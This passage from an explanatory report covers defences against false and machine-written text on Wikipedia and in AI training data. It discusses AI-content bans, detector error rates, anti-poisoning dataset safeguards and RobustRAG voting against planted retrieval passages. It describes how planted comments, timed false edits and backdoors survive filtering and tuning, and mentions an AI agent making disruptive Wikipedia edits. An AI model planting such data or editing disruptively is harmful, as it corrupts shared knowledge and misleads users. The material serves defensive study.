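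The ban addresses a difference in effort, since a chatbot can write a page in seconds but a volunteer may need hours to check its sources. Ellia Lebleu, who proposed the rule, told Adair that an AI agent can cause much more disruption than a person, even one using a chatbot. Earlier that month, a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others.

A ban does little by itself, because anyone can still paste in chatbot text without saying so. The number of flagged articles fell in early 2026, but it is still unclear whether the new rules caused this. The ban may work partly by leading chatbots to refuse requests. According to IBTimes UK, Lebleu said that Claude has sometimes refused to write a Wikipedia article because of the site's policies. People can get around this by using open models, but she thought the refusals might deter those who don't know the technology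 well.

The ban still left volunteers with the text that was already there. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets them remove much of it without checking every claim. At least one of four conditions must apply to the editor who added the text:

- Administrators have blocked the editor for AI use.
- The editor is inactive.
- The editor admits to using AI and agrees to the cleanup.
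- Other editors have agreed at a noticeboard that removal is appropriate.

The edits must also match the timing and pattern of other edits that are very likely machine-written. Volunteers can then revert them without review. If the editor is an article's only significant contributor, volunteers can propose deleting the whole article, and an administrator deletes it after five days unless someone objects. Anyone can restore the text, but they must first check it against its sources and fix any problems.

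Deleting flagged text unless someone verifies it moves the work of checking from the people who want to remove the text to the people who want to keep it. It also removes accurate text that nobody has time to check. More than two thirds of the flagged articles in Wiki Education's audit failed verification, so at that rate, up to a third of the articles deleted this way might have passed.

### Detection, warning and reversal

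Wiki Education needed about half of its staff for a month to review the 178 articles in that audit. Some articles were so bad that the staff proposed deleting them, but other editors withdrew several proposals. From the second half of 2025, Wiki Education tried to stop the text earlier by running participants' edits through Pangram almost in real time and emailing those whose text Pangram flagged. Staff reverted flagged text in live articles unless the participant, an instructor or another Wikipedian had already done so.

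Pangram raised 1,406 alerts in those six months, but only 314 concerned live articles. Most alerts came from practice pages where participants did early exercises, which meant many people got a warning before they changed an article. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that of the 6,357 new editors in the autumn term, 3% had more than one alert and 5% had an alert for a live article.

Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add machine-written text to articles, but measured 5%. The 25% was projected from the trend in earlier terms, without a control group, and chatbot use might have levelled off even without the warnings. The same detector triggered the warnings and measured the result, so a participant who learned to disguise chatbot text would count as a success. A better test would be to send warnings to some randomly chosen classes but not others, then have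 staff check citations in both groups without knowing which had been warned.

Even so, there are good reasons to think the programme helped. A warning during a practice exercise does almost no harm and gives the student time to start again. Instructors could restore flagged text if they confirmed it was accurate and found each fact in the cited source. Many tried and found that they could not verify the text.

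Pangram had trouble with bibliographies and outlines, which mix sentences with lists and references. Wiki Education stopped sending warnings for those exercises and began extracting the prose before running the detector. Minor corrections with the writing tool Grammarly never triggered an alert, but text from its more advanced features did.

### Base rates and wrongly accused editors

How often a detector's flags are wrong depends on how much of the text is machine-written. The table shows an illustrative example in which a detector checks 1,000 articles from each group and catches 70% of the machine-written ones.

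| Who wrote the articles | Machine-written share | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 20% | 1% | 140 | 8 | 5% |
| Long-standing editors | 1% | 1% | 7 | 10 | 59% |
| Long-standing editors | 1% | 1 in 24,000 | 7 | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| Newcomers whose writing confuses the detector | 20% | 24% | 140 | 192 | 58% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% is acceptable for newcomers but means that most accusations against long-standing editors are false. At 1 in 24,000, Pangram's own figure according to The Week's *Pangram*, the problem almost disappears. The independent tests on abstracts and web pages also found very few false alarms, but they didn't cover text by editors who write in a second language.

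That gap matters because detectors can do much worse on unusual writing. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 14 detectors averaged 96% accuracy on human-written texts, but only 76% on human-written texts machine-translated into English. The last row of the table uses the 76% figure. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba et al., 2026) tested detectors on realistic Wikipedia editing tasks and concluded that most are still unreliable for automatic use on sites like Wikipedia.

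People are not necessarily better judges. Morgenstern and colleagues collected 11,882 cases between October 2024 and September 2026 in which editors tagged an English Wikipedia page as AI-generated. Only about half of the tags came with a reason. Over time the reasons got shorter, and a growing share only cited a noticeboard discussion without identifying anything in the text, which makes the accusation hard for an editor to answer.

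Three editors placed 70% of the tags whose author was known. If one of them misreads a certain style, the same mistake may recur on hundreds of pages. Morgenstern and colleagues also surveyed students in Vermont, who took neutral, unemotional writing as a sign of AI, whereas Wikipedia editors were suspicious of enthusiasm. They conclude that people often react to writing that seems wrong for its setting, whoever wrote it. They did not check which tags were correct, so the study can't show how many editors were falsely accused.

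People who did write a text themselves have little way to prove it. The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza says he wrote all of his prize-winning story himself, although Pangram flagged almost all of it (The Week). Wikipedia's editors partly allow for this problem. Under their guideline on writing articles with large language models, style alone is not enough to justify sanctions, and editors should consider whether the text complies with the site's content policies. Lebleu says her group also looks at behaviour, such as an editor creating five long articles within five minutes.

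Presumptive removal offers less protection. The guideline counts anyone with five or fewer article edits in the past 30 days as inactive, and many ordinary volunteers edit no more than that. Anyone can remove their edits without review if the edits fit a pattern of likely AI use, even if the editor has not been blocked or admitted anything.

A fairer use of detectors is to decide which text someone should check first. If the sources support the text, it matters less who wrote it. IBTimes UK reports that one volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their cited sources. Lebleu warns that it will sometimes be wrong, but sees it as a first step towards catching clear cases in bulk. The tool would also catch unsupported claims written by people, which AI detectors are not designed to find.

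### Safeguards when building a dataset

A developer can add checks that the knowledge base doesn't have. The table lists the main proposals.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of listed files | Someone changes a file after the list appears | In use | Also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing |
| Delayed snapshots | Well-timed false edits | Proposed | Slightly older text |
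| Randomly timed snapshots | Well-timed false edits | Proposed | Little |
| Separate treatment of comments | Planted comments | Proposed | Some useful discussion |
| Provenance weighting | Text from pages where anyone can post | Proposed | Less weight for good open sites |
| Comparing successive crawls | Text added between crawls | Proposed | Many false alarms on busy pages |

Hashes stop an attacker who buys an expired domain, but not an error that was in the file from the start.

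Delaying the release of a Wikipedia snapshot gives editors time to remove bad edits before developers use it. In an illustrative case, people make 100 false edits a day. Editors revert 90 of them within an hour, and the other ten last 100 days each. An ordinary snapshot then contains about 1,004 false edits, nearly all of them long-lived. If the publisher waits two days and removes every edit that editors revert during that time, 980 remain.

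The delay barely changes the total, but it lowers the chance that a false edit made just before the snapshot will remain in it from nearly 100% to 10%. Real attacks would probably survive more often, because at least half of the planted falsehoods in Magnus's test lasted 48 hours. A delay is still a small drawback for a training corpus that developers will use for a year or more.

Copying articles at random times helps keep short-lived false edits out of a snapshot. If the software copies each article at a random moment during a ten-day period, a false edit that survives for an hour has about a 0.4% chance of being included. Random timing doesn't help against a subtle error that nobody notices for months.

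Graf and colleagues suggest that developers either strip out comments before extracting a page's text or filter them separately, for instance by quality or age. They found comments on only 3.4% of pages, so removing them would discard little text overall. The software would first have to detect comment sections, which should be easier because 85.2% of pages with comments use WordPress. Sites like Reddit and Stack Overflow would need an exception because users' posts are their main content.

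Their second proposal is to give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, or to flag them. If a developer kept only one in ten such pages, an attacker who wanted 250 comments in the corpus would need about 63,000 successful posts instead of 6,300. But a developer can learn little about an article from the open comment form below it. A strict version of the rule would also count against Wikipedia, which lets people edit most pages without an account.

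Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. Any popular blog would trigger this check. Checking for text that has disappeared between crawls might be more useful, because a moderator may have removed it. A developer could drop such passages from the older copy, with much the same effect as a delayed snapshot. Graf and colleagues did not test any of their proposals, so it is unclear how much poison these would stop.

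Developers can't rely on later training to undo the effects of harmful contributions that get past vetting and filtering, since instruction tuning weakened some planted preferences but left several backdoors in place.

### Detecting machine-written text in a corpus

The dataset safeguards above are aimed mostly at deliberate attacks. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, address ordinary machine-written text instead. Their method estimates whether a collection of unknown origin contains such text before anyone trains on it, without knowing which model wrote it. It measures three things:

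1. how varied the vocabulary is;
2. how quickly word sequences fall off from common to rare;
3. how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. They tend to disagree less about machine-written text.

The method then compares these measurements with a sample of text from before chatbots became common:

score = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Here *f* holds the three measurements, *μ* holds their averages in the clean sample, and Σ describes how much each normally varies and how they vary together. If the measurements were unrelated and lay 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their averages, the score would be √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. When two measurements usually move together, Σ keeps the score from counting the same oddity twice.

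The first results are modest. In a test on small collections with different amounts of artificial text, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true amount, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. Myakala and colleagues attribute this to the artificial text, which they had written by hand from repetitive templates. In tests with real model output, the method scored a machine-written document higher than a human-written one 82% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, but each test used only 12 documents of each kind.

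False alarms depended heavily on how the team set the threshold. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but a simple threshold flagged 21% of the clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of clean text lowered the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% for every type of text. Most of the clean documents came from templates too, so real contracts or medical notes might still trigger more false alarms.

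The method has not yet been shown to produce a better model. The team trained a small model on eight invented facts mixed with artificial text, then removed the most suspicious parts of the collection. The artificial text had hardly harmed the model, so there was almost nothing to restore. Removing 75% of the collection also deleted some of the facts, and the model recalled only six of the eight in one version of the test and five in the other.

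Computing time is another obstacle. The full method took 3,674 to 7,047 processor-core hours per billion tokens, so the 5.93 trillion tokens in the Dolma 3 mixture would take 22 to 42 million. Running the language models only on borderline material cut computing time by about 62%. Graphics chips would probably cut it much further, but the team had none to test this on.

Myakala and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to fool the method. Even a perfect version would detect machine-written text, not false text. It would miss a wrong date written by a person and might discard an accurate page that a model had rewritten.

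### Answering when some passages are false

An AI system's last chance to stop a false claim is when it composes its answer. Normally the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can influence how it treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and software combines the answers. One version keeps only keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers, and the model writes its final answer from those. For some questions, the researchers proved that the answer would stay good whatever a limited number of planted passages contained.

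As a simplified example, suppose the software retrieves ten passages and the answer with the most votes wins. If the model reads every passage correctly, six genuine passages outvote four planted ones, but five against five is a tie. The method therefore tolerates up to four planted passages.

In practice, some genuine passages will be vague. Suppose each genuine passage gives the right answer 80% of the time and no answer otherwise, while every planted passage gives the same false answer.

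| Planted passages | Genuine passages | Chance that the right answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 7 | 96.7% |
| 4 | 6 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% (a tie at best) |

The protection therefore weakens before planted passages make up half of what the system reads. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question. If the search returned all five to a system that reads ten passages, they would at least tie with the other five.

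A majority rule does worst when only one good source exists. Suppose one of the ten passages gives the date of a village church and the other nine don't mention it. If the rule requires six matching answers, the system gives no date, although it has found the right one. If the answer with the most votes wins, the system gives the right date by one vote to none. But then two planted pages would outvote the genuine one, and a single planted page would succeed if the genuine one were missing.

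Counting votes cannot solve this, because any rule that accepts a lone honest page also accepts a lone planted one. The system needs other information, such as who published the page and when. It could also give the date and tell the user that only one source supports it.

Reading passages separately has other drawbacks. The model has to run once for each passage and may have to run again to combine the answers. The model can also miss answers that no single passage contains. If one page names the town where an author was born and another names the town's river, neither page alone answers a question about the river in the author's home town.

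Votes also mean little if the passages are copies, which is why the majority rule failed in Chen and colleagues' experiment. An AI system that requires independent sources would have to group pages by origin before counting them, so that the Pravda network's 88 sites shared one vote. Matching phrases, shared mistakes and common ownership can reveal copying. Copying is harder to detect when a chatbot has paraphrased the original, because the wording no longer matches. Like the Community Notes rule, this approach gives more weight to agreement between sources that don't usually agree than to the number of sources.

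### What stricter checking costs

Stricter checks let fewer errors into a collection, but they can also drive away people who correct errors. The site in the earlier example gets 1,000 new errors a day, which last five days on average, so it has 5,000 errors at any time. If a stricter rule cut new errors to 800 a day but discouraged so many volunteers that errors lasted seven days on average, the total would rise to 5,600. If they lasted six days, it would fall to 4,800, and the rule would have helped.

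The study of 17 language editions suggests that reviewing edits in advance need not have such a large effect on participation. Being accused of using AI might discourage people more, because the accusation is about their honesty and not just one edit. Most machine-written submissions come from new editors, so they get most of the warnings. Wiki Education's participants had training and staff to help them after a warning, which most new volunteers don't have.

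Checking before publication also delays good edits. If review takes three days, an AI system that reads only approved pages will repeat an old drug warning or an athlete's former club for three days after someone submits the correction. The delay grows when reviewers can't keep up. A team that reviewed 20 articles a day would need over five months to clear the 3,366 translations that were once waiting for review on Korean Wikipedia, even if nobody added any more.

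Strict rules can hurt small language editions the most, because few people can review a translation in both languages and detectors tend to do worse outside English. A system that requires several independent sources will also refuse more questions in a language with few of them. But weaker checks are riskier in these languages too because, as Graf and colleagues note, planted text could more easily make up a large share of what is online. Closing Greenlandic Wikipedia stopped people from adding garbled translations, but it also kept anyone from writing good articles there.
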